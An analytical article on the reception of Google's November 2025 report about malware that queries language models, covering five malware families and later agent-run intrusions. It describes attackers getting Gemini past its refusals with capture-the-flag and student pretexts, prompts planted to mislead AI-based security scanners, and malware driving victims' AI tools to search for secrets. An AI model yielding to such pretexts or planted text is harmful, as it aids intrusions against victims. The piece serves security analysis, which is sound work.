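# How security researchers and the press received Google's November 2025 report on AI-enabled malware

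## What Google reported in November 2025

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks hackers, including state-backed spies and criminal gangs, as well as covert online propaganda campaigns (information operations). On 5 November 2025, it published the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report on how these groups use artificial intelligence. The report described five families of malicious software (malware) that involve AI in some way. In the summary, GTIG announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Some journalists and security practitioners took this to mean that AI malware had arrived. Others thought the samples were immature and the announcement was exaggerated. They disagreed partly because they were focusing on different statements in the report.

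The AI in the report is the large language model (LLM), which produces text or computer code in response to a written request, or prompt. Most people use LLMs through a chat window, but programs can also send them requests through an application programming interface (API), usually with a key or token that works like a password. Hackers were already using LLMs to help them write malware. This AI-assisted malware runs without a model, like any other program. GTIG described what it presented as a new kind of malware, which sends requests to an LLM while running on a victim's machine. GTIG calls this "just-in-time" AI, though "LLM-querying malware" is a plainer name.

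The difference matters for antivirus software that uses signature-based detection, which recognises malware by its code. A program that fetches its instructions from a model, or has a model rewrite them, could in principle look different every time. Behavioural detection instead recognises malware by what it does on a machine, such as copying every document in a folder and sending the copies abroad, and that behaviour is the same whether a person or a model wrote the commands.

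### The baseline and the four findings

The November report announced a new phase in hackers' use of AI. It updated *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report GTIG had published in January 2025 on how hackers had used Gemini, Google's own LLM, during 2024. According to TechTarget's summary, the January report found that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini without finding novel techniques. Google still held that view in April, when Sandra Joyce (2025), the vice-president for Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google newsletter for security executives, that attackers were making existing kinds of attack more efficient and not inventing new ones. She added that much of the public discussion could feel "overly alarmist".

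The first of GTIG's four key findings was the LLM-querying malware, and the second was that hackers use pretexts to get past Gemini's safeguards. In one case, a China-linked hacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in an already compromised system, and Gemini declined. The hacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition, and got useful answers. An Iranian group posed as students and asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. This exposure helped Google disrupt the campaign.

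The third finding was that the underground market for illicit AI tools had matured, with subscription tiers and advertising much like those of legitimate products. Sellers advertised almost every notable tool as helping with phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into opening a file or giving up a password. The fourth was that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China were still using Gemini at every stage of an attack, from researching targets to extracting data. GTIG itself said that much of this activity resembled what it had described in January. The claim of a new phase therefore rests almost entirely on the first finding and the five malware families that GTIG listed in a table.

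### Five families under one label

| Family | What it does | What part AI plays | GTIG's status label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL | Opens a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the machine (a reverse shell) | Queries no LLM; carries text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Runs a decoy installer and tries to lodge itself on the machine (a dropper) | Is meant to have Gemini rewrite its code | Experimental |
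| PROMPTLOCK | Searches, extracts and encrypts files (ransomware) | An LLM writes the scripts that it runs | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects system details and documents and sends them to the attacker (a data miner) | An LLM writes the commands that it runs | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' access tokens (a credential stealer) | Uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |

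GTIG's umbrella term "AI-enabled malware" covers quite different things here. Four of the five families query a model at run time, or are at least designed to. The fifth, FRUITSHELL, is a publicly available tool that does not use AI itself. Its author planted prompts in the code in the hope of misleading defenders' LLM-based scanners.

### PROMPTFLUX, the unfinished self-rewriter

Of the malware families, PROMPTFLUX comes closest to the popular picture of AI malware, but it is also the least finished of those that GTIG attributed to attackers. GTIG identified it in early June 2025. According to The Register's *Attackers abuse Gemini AI to develop ‘Thinking Robot’ malware* (2025), it turned up on VirusTotal, a public service that checks files against many antivirus products, where its developer seemed to be testing how often it got caught.

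PROMPTFLUX is designed to rewrite itself repeatedly. It shows the user a harmless-looking installer as cover. A module that its author named "Thinking Robot" periodically requests new code from Gemini that antivirus software will not recognise. The prompt specifies that the answer contain only code, so that the program can use it without human help. PROMPTFLUX is then supposed to save the new version of itself in the Windows Startup folder, so that it runs whenever the computer starts, and repeat the process. If this worked, an antivirus signature written for one version might not detect the next.

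In the sample that GTIG described in most detail, PROMPTFLUX did not rewrite itself, because its author had commented out the self-update function so that the computer would skip it. The program did log Gemini's answers to a file, and GTIG took the log and the disabled function as clear evidence that the author intended the program to rewrite itself. The author had also limited the number of requests to Gemini, another sign of testing. GTIG concluded that PROMPTFLUX in its current state showed no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. The table in the same report, however, describes regeneration in the present tense as the program's "primary capability", and only the label "Experimental" suggests these limits.

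GTIG found several variants, including one that replaced the Thinking Robot function with a function designed to have Gemini rewrite the entire program every hour. The prompt required each new version to keep the decoy, the API key and the rewriting instructions, so that every copy could in theory produce another. GTIG described this design but gave no instance of the variant producing successive versions on a victim's machine.

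Nobody has publicly tied PROMPTFLUX to a known group, though GTIG thought its file names were typical of financially motivated criminals. The malware's code contained an API key for Gemini, which Google itself runs. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the activity, and wrote that it had used the case to train Gemini to refuse such requests.

### PROMPTSTEAL, used against Ukraine

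PROMPTSTEAL is much stronger evidence of "active operations". GTIG reported that APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian state, had used it against Ukraine in June 2025. GTIG said this was the first time it had seen malware query an LLM in a live operation.

Ukraine had publicly reported the same malware before Google did. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), an advisory from the country's computer emergency response team, named it LAMEHUG. On 10 July the team learned of emails circulating among executive bodies of the Ukrainian government that claimed to come from a ministry official and carried the malware in an attached archive. The attackers had sent them from a hijacked email account and ran the operation from hijacked servers. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025),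 from the state agency above CERT-UA, repeated the account in English on 28 July, more than three months before Google's report. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the two names as the same software.

PROMPTSTEAL is disguised as an image generator. While the user works through its menus, the program sends prompts in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the API of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts such models. One prompt is for commands that gather details of the computer and its network, and another is for commands that copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the folders where people usually keep them. The program runs the commands the model returns, "blindly" in GTIG's word, and sends the results to a server the attackers control. GTIG thought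 the attackers were probably using stolen Hugging Face tokens.

The attackers wrote fixed prompts in advance, and the model turned each one into Windows commands. CERT-UA described these commands as the product of "statically entered text". The exact commands might vary between runs, but they would do the same job. Neither description has the model choosing a target or reacting to what it finds. GTIG did report that newer samples hid their code better and communicated with their operators differently, but it did not attribute either change to an LLM at run time.

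CERT-UA linked the attacks to APT28 with moderate confidence, while GTIG named the group without giving a confidence level.

### QUIETVAULT and PROMPTLOCK

QUIETVAULT gets less attention than PROMPTSTEAL, even though its damage is better documented. It reached victims through Nx, a popular toolkit for software developers. Strumpflohner (2025) wrote in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, that attackers stole the project's publishing token and used it on 26 August 2025 to publish malicious versions of several packages over four hours. QUIETVAULT then collected tokens for GitHub, where developers store code, and NPM, where they download it, and posted the tokens to public GitHub pages.

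Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes what happened to one QUIETVAULT victim. An employee's code editor updated an Nx plug-in, which ran the malware, and the malware stole a GitHub token. Within 72 hours another group of hackers had used the token to gain full administrator rights over the company's cloud systems. The group then copied files and destroyed production servers. AI had a narrow role in the attack. The malware found an LLM tool on the employee's computer and had it attempt to list configuration files that might hold secrets. Google's own publications don't make it quite clear how much this contributed. Google Cloud wrote only of an attempt, whereas the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm, credited the prompts with helping to locate and steal tokens. Either way, much of the harm came from ordinary causes, above all a cloud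 account with far too many permissions.

PROMPTLOCK turned out to be the work of academic researchers, not an attacker. The security company ESET (2025) found samples on VirusTotal and announced them as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but noted that it had not seen the program in actual attacks. The program uses an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, through software for running models locally, so it needs no key that an AI company could revoke. On 3 September 2025 ESET added that academics had contacted it about their prototype, which closely resembled the samples. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), describes an LLM carrying out a ransomware attack under controlled conditions, from the first search of the files to the ransom note. The researchers left out the means to survive a restart, spread between machines or use advanced evasion. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to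 Operate and Evade Detection* states that the engineering school's own researchers created PROMPTLOCK.

GTIG listed PROMPTLOCK in its table as a proof of concept, meaning code written to show that a technique is possible. But it did not mention the university, and it put the table under the heading "Threat Actors Developing Novel AI Capabilities".

### The claim and its caveats

In the first paragraph of its summary, GTIG wrote that adversaries "are deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" and that the new phase involved "tools that dynamically alter behavior mid-execution". The first statement is accurate, since PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT both used an LLM during real thefts. The samples support the second less well. PROMPTFLUX, the program that was meant to transform itself, was not in operation, and the two that were in operation used models for fixed tasks. The first key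 finding makes this less clear because it names PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL together and then lists, as if for both, the ability to generate scripts and to disguise their own code. A hurried reader could conclude that Russian intelligence had malware that rewrites itself, although GTIG did not describe any.

Google's other publications of the same day, 5 November, used softer wording. Google (2025), a short announcement, described adversaries as "experimenting" with AI-enabled operations. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, described them as "experimenting with deploying" the malware, but in the next sentence described a shift from experimentation to wider use.

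The report contains many caveats, which differ in scope. GTIG described all LLM-querying malware, including PROMPTSTEAL, as "still nascent". Its remark that some of the new techniques were experimental applies to only part of the table, presumably the two families with that label. Its statement that the malware could not yet compromise a device or network applies only to PROMPTFLUX, not to QUIETVAULT or PROMPTSTEAL. When GTIG contrasted productivity with novel capabilities, it was referring to people who use Gemini as an assistant, such as the North Korean group that had it draft excuses in Spanish for postponing meetings.

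Near the end of the report, GTIG wrote that it had seen no evidence of "any breakthrough capabilities". The sentence refers to information operations, not to the five malware families. Propagandists had used Gemini to draft articles and build tools, but GTIG had not found the articles in circulation or evidence that the tools worked. This is the easiest of the report's caveats to misapply, because out of context it looks like a retraction of the summary.

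Three months later, though, GTIG did say something close to the misreading. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) extended the denial to state-backed hacking groups, saying that GTIG had not yet seen any of them achieve breakthrough capabilities "that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It also described the experimental malware families of late 2025 as proofs of concept and early indicators. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported far more advanced uses of AI by other attackers, but still described PROMPTFLUX as notable for its "experimentation". Mandiant was less careful to distinguish experiments from malware in use, and listed both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL as malware that adversaries had deployed. Even so, it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

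## The view that AI-enabled malware had arrived

Journalists who covered the report in November 2025 mostly highlighted the same facts, but their headlines varied widely. The boldest were Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* and SiliconANGLE's *Google warns that a new era of self-evolving, AI-driven malware has begun* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* and Smalley's *New malware uses AI to adapt during attacks, report finds*, for the news site The Record, were closer to GTIG's summary. Decipher's *Google: Threat Actors Testing AI During Malware Execution* (2025) was more cautious. ITPro's *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware* was the most reassuring, although it continued "but that won't last long".

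All six articles included some of Google's caveats, but three did not mention that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a device, which was the most useful caveat for a reader worried about self-rewriting malware.

| Outlet | Where the first caveats appear | Does it report that PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Sixth paragraph (PROMPTFLUX still in development) and ninth ("pretty nascent"), counting bullet points | No |
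| SiliconANGLE | Fifth paragraph (many examples "remain experimental") | No |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Fourth paragraph ("nascent") | No, only that its author is still developing it |
| Smalley | Fourth paragraph ("experimental") | Yes, in the fifth |
| Decipher | Headline ("Testing") | Yes |
| ITPro | Headline | Yes, but applies it to all the new techniques |

### What the coverage got wrong

Axios made the most misleading error when it wrote that PROMPTSTEAL, unlike conventional malware, "lets hackers interact with it using prompts". The hackers wrote the prompts in advance, and the program sends them to the model by itself. Axios may have misread GTIG's description of the program's disguise, a fake image generator that guides "the user", meaning the victim, through a series of prompts. The error makes a program with a fixed task, stealing documents, sound like one that hackers can direct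 while it runs inside the victim's network.

SiliconANGLE described PROMPTFLUX as rewriting itself every hour and continually mutating. This description merged two variants, one with the "Thinking Robot" module and one with the hourly schedule, and presented the developer's plan as a working function. Geller (2025) wrote in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* that Google had found at least five malware families "that use AI to reinvent themselves". Only PROMPTFLUX's developer attempted that, and FRUITSHELL doesn't use AI at all. Geller also wrote that hackers had recently begun using AI to develop malware, but this was not new.

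Specialists also overgeneralised. In *AI Autopsy*, a feature for Assured Intelligence, David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told O'Flaherty (2025) that all the samples call Gemini to modify their source code. Only one of the five families, PROMPTFLUX, does this.

ITPro made the opposite error. It reported that "these new techniques" could not compromise a victim's network or device, although Google had not dismissed the threat and ITPro itself had noted a few paragraphs earlier that PROMPTSTEAL was already in operational use.

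GTIG is partly to blame for the alarmed accounts. When Axios wrote that both PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL disguise their own code, it was quoting GTIG's first key finding.

### The case that something had changed

The best argument for "arrival", which does not depend on any of these mistakes, is that with PROMPTSTEAL a state-backed group ran a model's output on victims' machines during a real espionage operation. Until 2025, hackers had used LLMs before or around an attack, to write phishing emails or debug code. Rik Ferguson, vice-president of security intelligence at the security vendor Forescout, told O'Flaherty that Google's findings were the first to show AI operating inside the kill chain, the industry's term for the sequence of steps in an attack. That seems right, but Ferguson was too generous when he said that PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL called a model "to mutate, plan and fetch fresh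 functions on demand". PROMPTFLUX was supposed to mutate and PROMPTSTEAL did fetch commands, but GTIG did not describe either of them planning anything.

CPO Magazine said the malware would be a game changer if sophisticated attackers were now adopting it. One such attacker, APT28, had done so, though only with fixed prompts.

Supporters also argued that antivirus software would have trouble detecting such malware. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, told ITPro that signature-based detection "may struggle to follow the changes", and compared the discovery to a science fiction film come to life. Kirkwood recommended looking for anomalous behaviour, which Exabeam's products do. The advice is still sound, but the concern about signatures applies more to PROMPTFLUX as it was planned than to PROMPTSTEAL as it was used. PROMPTSTEAL didn't rewrite itself, so defenders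 could still write signatures for the program and its prompts, at least until its developers changed them.

Cory Michal is chief security officer at AppOmni, which sells security for online business software. He gave Infosecurity Magazine similar advice and suggested watching for unexpected traffic to AI services. Such traffic can be a useful warning even when no model is involved. For example, Decipher reported that Microsoft had found a backdoor, SesameOp, that used an OpenAI service only to store and relay the attackers' commands.

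Other vendors looked further ahead. Max Gannon of Cofense, an anti-phishing company, expected criminals to sell subscription kits that would generate every part of an attack for buyers with no expertise. Nick Tausek of Swimlane, which sells security automation, told ITPro that malware able to adapt to its surroundings would be much harder to detect and predict, but he also said there were no recorded instances of malware using AI to adapt during an attack. His warning was therefore a forecast, somewhat at odds with the headlines about malware that was already adapting this way.

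Google's staff were mostly more restrained than the vendors commenting on their work. *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a blog post by GTIG's Larsen, repeated the claim of a new phase but distinguished PROMPTSTEAL, which was in live use, from PROMPTFLUX, an experiment that "attempts" to modify itself. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told O'Flaherty that most of the activity was experimental but that "it's a step forward from hypothetical" and would soon be practical. Billy Leonard, GTIG's technical lead, told Axios, "This isn't 'the sky is falling, end of the world,'" but Axios put the remark at the end of an article whose headline gave the opposite impression.

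Google also has a commercial interest. It sells threat intelligence, and the page that carries the report invites readers to book a demonstration. It also sells access to Gemini, which Leonard contrasted with open models. Leonard said that Google can add safeguards to Gemini, whereas hackers can download open models and remove theirs. O'Flaherty quoted a statement in which Leonard said that safeguards had driven many criminals to models from the underground market. The contrast is fair but incomplete. Three months later, GTIG reported that criminals struggled to develop their own models. Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, actually ran on commercial products, including Gemini.

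### Whether such malware spread

In November 2025 GTIG wrote that it was only starting to see "this type of activity" and expected it to increase. It had just discussed both malware that uses AI while running and attackers' more ambitious use of AI in general, so the forecast could refer to either. Judging by reports from the following year, whether the forecast was right depends on which one GTIG meant.

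GTIG's next two reports each described one new LLM-querying family in detail. February's was HONESTCUE, which prompts Gemini for a short program that downloads and runs more malware, then compiles that program in memory so it need not be saved to disk. GTIG noted that the prompt looks innocent out of context, which makes it hard for a model's safeguards to catch. But a single VirusTotal user had submitted the samples, and GTIG thought they were probably the work of one person or a small group still at the proof-of-concept stage. GTIG had first seen HONESTCUE in September 2025, so the samples predate the forecast. It now expected "exploratory testing" to increase. The coverage was again bolder than the report, as in SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026).

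In May GTIG described PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones that ESET had discovered. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen. Gemini returns an action and a position, the malware taps or swipes there, and the cycle repeats. ESET had reported that the malware used this process to pin itself in the list of recent apps so that it would keep running. GTIG thought its developers had designed it for a wider range of tasks. PROMPTSPY is a technical advance on PROMPTSTEAL because the model responds to what is happening on the device, and it comes much closer to the adaptive malware that Tausek had in mind. However, GTIG described PROMPTSPY's capabilities without identifying any particular victim, and it found no apps containing the malware on Google Play.

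The same report shows how loose labelling can easily inflate the count of AI-enabled malware. GTIG applied the term to CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which hackers linked to Russia had used against Ukrainian organisations. As GTIG describes them, neither queries a model. They are AI-assisted malware of the older kind, because an LLM had written harmless filler to disguise their code, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting in LONGSTREAM. GTIG also confused HONESTCUE with PROMPTFLUX. It wrote that HONESTCUE prompts Gemini for ways to disguise and modify itself, as it had said of PROMPTFLUX in November, although in February it had explicitly distinguished the two on this point.

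Researchers outside Google also found little evidence that AI-enabled malware was being used in attacks. Fetterman (2026), in *The Closed Quorum*, described CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that Cisco's Talos research group had found. It has up to four LLMs vote on its next step, then carries out the winning choice without commands from an operator. The options are fixed and include stealing data and securing a foothold on the machine. Talos linked the developer to posts on criminal forums, but it had not confirmed any attack with the program, and the public version contained only placeholder keys for the AI services. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) reported that only 12 of 405 samples with some AI element had appeared on the customer machines it monitors.

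There is better evidence that FRUITSHELL's trick spread, though the trick involves no AI model on the attacker's side. Markovic (2026), in *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, reported that Talos had traced one piece of text for suppressing AI-based analysis to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The text turned up in unrelated malware within a year of its first confirmed use by attackers.

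So LLM-querying malware became more varied and more ambitious over the year, but there is little public evidence that it became common in attacks.

### Agents running intrusions

The large increase came from AI agents. An agent is software in which an LLM plans steps, carries them out with other tools and adjusts to the results. Attackers usually run agents on machines they control and use them to scan and break into the victim's systems. These attacks don't require placing malware that queries a model on the victim's systems, so they differ from the development GTIG announced in November 2025. They are more like the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed later that month.

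In February 2026 GTIG saw growing interest in agents among hackers but had not yet seen them use the autonomous capabilities available in real attacks. By May it had analysed a suspected Chinese group that used two agent tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. In September GTIG published *From Prompting to Autonomy*. According to CyberInsider, the report described a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used agents there to build and launch a credential-stealing operation in less than six hours. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without constant supervision, and the operation collected thousands of other organisations' credentials. GTIG stressed that the techniques themselves were familiar.

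The number of victims then rose quickly. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reported that at least three groups were abusing Cairn, an open-source agent platform unrelated to a Talos research toolkit of the same name. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered guidance on defending against "machine-speed intrusions" that use ARTEX and similar tools. These tools automate the simulated break-ins that companies commission to test their defences. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported an FBI warning, issued on 13 November, that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors.

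Three days after the FBI's warning, GTIG published *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its main example was exploit_agent, a system GTIG found on an exposed server with Russian-language comments in its files. When a software maker publishes a security fix, exploit_agent compares the old code with the new, infers the flaw, writes an attack and launches it. Data on the server suggested that the targets were French websites. GTIG called this the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws without human involvement.

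In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) went further, writing that no human was involved "at any stage of the intrusion". The sentence Otto quoted from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws, and according to Markovic the system was labelled a "pilot" in a comment in its configuration file. In September GTIG had said that it had not seen agents both find and exploit unknown flaws (zero-days) in real targets from start to finish. exploit_agent doesn't change that, because it works from fixes that are already public.

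GTIG was again careful about novelty, writing that the mechanics of the intrusions "remain the same", with attackers getting in through stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that the new difficulty was speed and scale. The tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. Much of the output was also poor. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October fixes for two PHP flaws, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025, but the total doesn't show how many attackers found with AI.

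GTIG's forecast therefore held up well if it meant attackers' operational use of AI, but remains largely unproven if it meant malware that queries a model. By November 2026, Google was also using the word "arrived", as Axios and others effectively had about AI-enabled malware a year earlier. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) applied the word to attacks run by agents and also promoted the company's own AI defence product.

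## The view that the samples were immature and overhyped

Critics of Google's report mostly accepted GTIG's description of the malware but objected to how much importance GTIG and the press gave it. Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher known for stopping the 2017 WannaCry ransomware outbreak, complained on LinkedIn that companies were "overblowing the significance of AI slop malware". The Hacker News (2025) quoted the post in its coverage of Google's report. Hutchins's detailed objections concern PROMPTFLUX and are much harder to apply to the two LLM-querying families that attackers had actually used.

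### Hutchins's objections to PROMPTFLUX

Hutchins first objected that the prompt assumes Gemini "just instinctively knows how to evade antiviruses (it doesn't)". GTIG described no step in which PROMPTFLUX tests its new code against a scanner and sends Gemini the result, so the model would be guessing. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, repeated the argument to O’Flaherty and concluded, "So in short, it doesn't work." That slightly overstates the case, because Hutchins himself said in April 2026, in an interview that Finch (2026) published as *AI malware*, that changing a couple of bytes can make a signature useless. A model can do that without special knowledge, though it would need a good deal of it to hide what a program does from behavioural detection.

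He also objected that nothing ensures that the new code differs from the old or that it works. The first objection is weaker, since LLMs normally generate text partly at random and rarely give the same long answer twice. The second is serious, especially for the variant designed to rewrite itself every hour. Its prompt specifies what each version must keep, but that doesn't guarantee that Gemini will return working code. Each version has to run to produce the next, so one faulty rewrite ends the chain. If 95% of rewrites worked, for example, only about 29% of chains would survive a day of hourly rewrites.

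Hutchins's last objection was that the malware's author had commented out the self-update function. GTIG had also reported this, but took it as a sign of the author's aim, while Hutchins took it as a reason not to attach much importance to the program. Both readings are reasonable, but GTIG's is about the future. The objection doesn't clearly apply to the hourly variant. GTIG did not describe that variant's rewriting function as disabled, but did not report seeing it work either.

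The way Google found PROMPTFLUX also supports Hutchins's view. According to Axios, Google's team was searching VirusTotal uploads for code that contacts Gemini. Such a search finds experiments whether or not they ever reach a victim.

By 25 November the LinkedIn post had been "partially redacted", according to O'Flaherty, who did not explain what had been removed or why. There is no sign that Hutchins had changed his mind, and in 2026 he made a broader version of the same argument.

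### Other practitioners' doubts

Gee thought Google's discoveries "pretty minor" and wanted companies to fix the basics first. He said large firms still lose months because someone phones a service desk and asks for a password reset. He recommended measures such as multi-factor authentication, rapid incident response and better control of login tokens. The QUIETVAULT victim whose stolen token opened the whole cloud system illustrates his point. But his argument is about priorities, and GTIG could be right about the malware even if companies have more urgent problems. His advice has held up better than his dismissal of the findings, since *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, September 2026) reported that experts still thought familiar security controls and policies could largely contain the risks from AI.

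David Sancho of Trend Micro argued that malware that depends on an outside AI service is fragile. It stops working if the service fails or cuts it off, and Google had already disabled the keys the samples used. The malware is also visible, because on a network where nobody uses Gemini, a request to Gemini's API is "a distinct signal".

This argument is convincing for PROMPTFLUX, which relied on Google, the company investigating it. It is weaker for PROMPTSTEAL, whose operators could steal more Hugging Face tokens, and for QUIETVAULT, which used its victims' own AI tools. With QUIETVAULT, defenders had no attacker's key to cancel and less reason to find the traffic odd. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Finch's interviewer that attackers who use Anthropic's model Claude can blend in at companies that also use it.

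Martin Kraemer of KnowBe4, a security training company, expected PROMPTLOCK and QUIETVAULT to have "limited to no impact" on defenders for now. He said that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal recognised PROMPTLOCK and more than half recognised QUIETVAULT. Those figures are less reassuring than Kraemer suggests, because a large share of the scanners evidently missed each program. They also date from November, almost three months after QUIETVAULT spread. Antivirus companies had plenty of time to add signatures in between, so the figures don't show how many scanners would have caught QUIETVAULT when it spread.

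### The malware in real use

QUIETVAULT does not fit the critics' view well because it did real damage. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* puts the theft at thousands of developer credentials. However, the AI part of the malware performed poorly. Wiz, a cloud security company that responded to the attack, analysed that part separately in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. According to *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a technical account that cites Wiz's research, about half of the compromised systems had an AI command-line tool installed, but theft through these tools succeeded less than 25% of the time because the models' safeguards rejected suspicious requests. The attackers still obtained around 100 working secrets from more than 20,000 files taken this way. Google's own publications had left unclear whether the prompts found anything. These results show that they did, but the attack would have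 been serious without them.

Most of Hutchins's criticisms of PROMPTFLUX don't apply to PROMPTSTEAL. Its author had not disabled the AI function, and the model needed no knowledge of antivirus software to write ordinary Windows commands for copying documents. The program also didn't depend on getting a different answer each time. The concern about reliability still applies, because PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever the model returns without checking it. A critic could also say that APT28 gained very little, because any competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware. That seems a fair criticism of the design, but APT28 still used the malware in a real operation.

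### Recorded Future's maturity scale

Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, proposed a five-level scale in *AI Malware* to separate real threats from marketing. At level 1 (Experimenting), people build prototypes. At level 2 (Adopting), attackers use AI to support familiar work, such as writing phishing emails or code. At level 3 (Optimizing), AI becomes part of the attack itself, for instance by generating commands on the victim's machine. At level 4 (Transforming), AI systems plan and carry out several steps with a human still involved. At level 5 (Scaling), they run whole campaigns without human oversight.

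| Family | Level | Recorded Future's reason |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | 1 | Google had labelled it experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | 1 | It was a proof of concept for an academic paper |
| FRUITSHELL | 2 | Its developer took LLM-based analysis into account |
| PROMPTSTEAL | 3 | APT28 used an LLM within its attack |
| QUIETVAULT | 3 | The attackers successfully used LLMs within their attack |

These ratings agree with GTIG's status labels, with the two experimental families at level 1. But Recorded Future thought vendors were claiming more in their announcements than others could verify. It counted four "first-ever" claims between July and November 2025, including those about PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTLOCK. It placed only one case at level 4, the contested espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, and none at level 5.

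The scale is useful as a summary, but it mixes how much the AI does with how seriously anyone has used the malware. PROMPTLOCK is at the bottom because academics built it, even though its model handles more of the attack than PROMPTSTEAL's does. FRUITSHELL ranks above PROMPTLOCK without using a model. Recorded Future also wrote that QUIETVAULT used AI to exploit GitHub's automation system, while GTIG said it used AI to search victims' machines for secrets, but Level 3 fits either account.

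### Self-rewriting code and behavioural detection

By April 2026 Hutchins was working for Expel and had broadened his argument. He now held that PROMPTFLUX would not have mattered much even if it had worked perfectly. Polymorphic malware, which rewrites its own code, is decades old, and the security industry responded to it with behavioural detection, which would work just as well if malware rewrote its code a billion times a second. Scholes (2026), in an article for Expel also called *AI malware*, summarised the point as "Behavioral detection already solves this." Hutchins also argued that criminals have little reason to build a worse version with an LLM, because they can already buy self-rewriting tools that work "very, very well".

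Hutchins had also tried using AI to write malware. When he posed as a beginner, he mostly got programs that did not work. When he drew on the knowledge of an intermediate attacker, he got common techniques, which security products are best at detecting. Using his full expertise, he could work a little faster, but the models gave him no technique he couldn't have found himself. He thinks the added speed hardly affects victims, because attackers write their malware before they break in, and a victim is no worse off if it took three hours to write rather than three months.

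The argument about detection is the best reply to the more excited headlines of November 2025, but it holds only if the victim has good behavioural detection and someone acts on the alerts. It also applies only to malware that changes its appearance, not what it does. A program that could choose a different method of theft after the first one failed would be a harder problem, though none of the five malware families in Google's report did that.

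### What Unit 42 counted

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, provided figures that seem to confirm Hutchins's view. It collected 405 samples with any connection to AI, however slight, including cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. When it looked for those exact files on the machines Palo Alto Networks protects, it found that 12 (3.0%) had appeared there, and all 12 had set off alerts. About 15 to 20 turned up in files that customers' security products had forwarded for analysis. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, samples that companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI brand name on it. Some of the demonstrations directed ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money.

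Unit 42 concluded that AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". That is true of AI-assisted malware but can't be true of LLM-querying malware, which gets its commands from a model while it runs. Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 files as querying a model. Eight of them were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe its author partly wrote with an LLM. (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text but lists eight files, which is the number needed to reach 12.) The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations. As SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* pointed out, another did not depend on AI for its behaviour, and Unit 42 had included it because it came with AI-themed lures.

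A bigger problem is that the study's endpoint data stop in June 2025, though Unit 42 published it in August 2026. The data end before the Ukrainian authorities learned of the PROMPTSTEAL emails in July 2025 and before QUIETVAULT spread that August, so the study could hardly have measured the growth that GTIG predicted in November. It also covers only Palo Alto Networks' customers, who have bought protection. And a search for exact files would miss any malware that had rewritten itself, because even a tiny change produces a different file hash. The study is good evidence that collections of "AI malware" consist mostly of tests and experiments, but much weaker evidence of how common LLM-querying malware was by August 2026.

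### What models can do in tests

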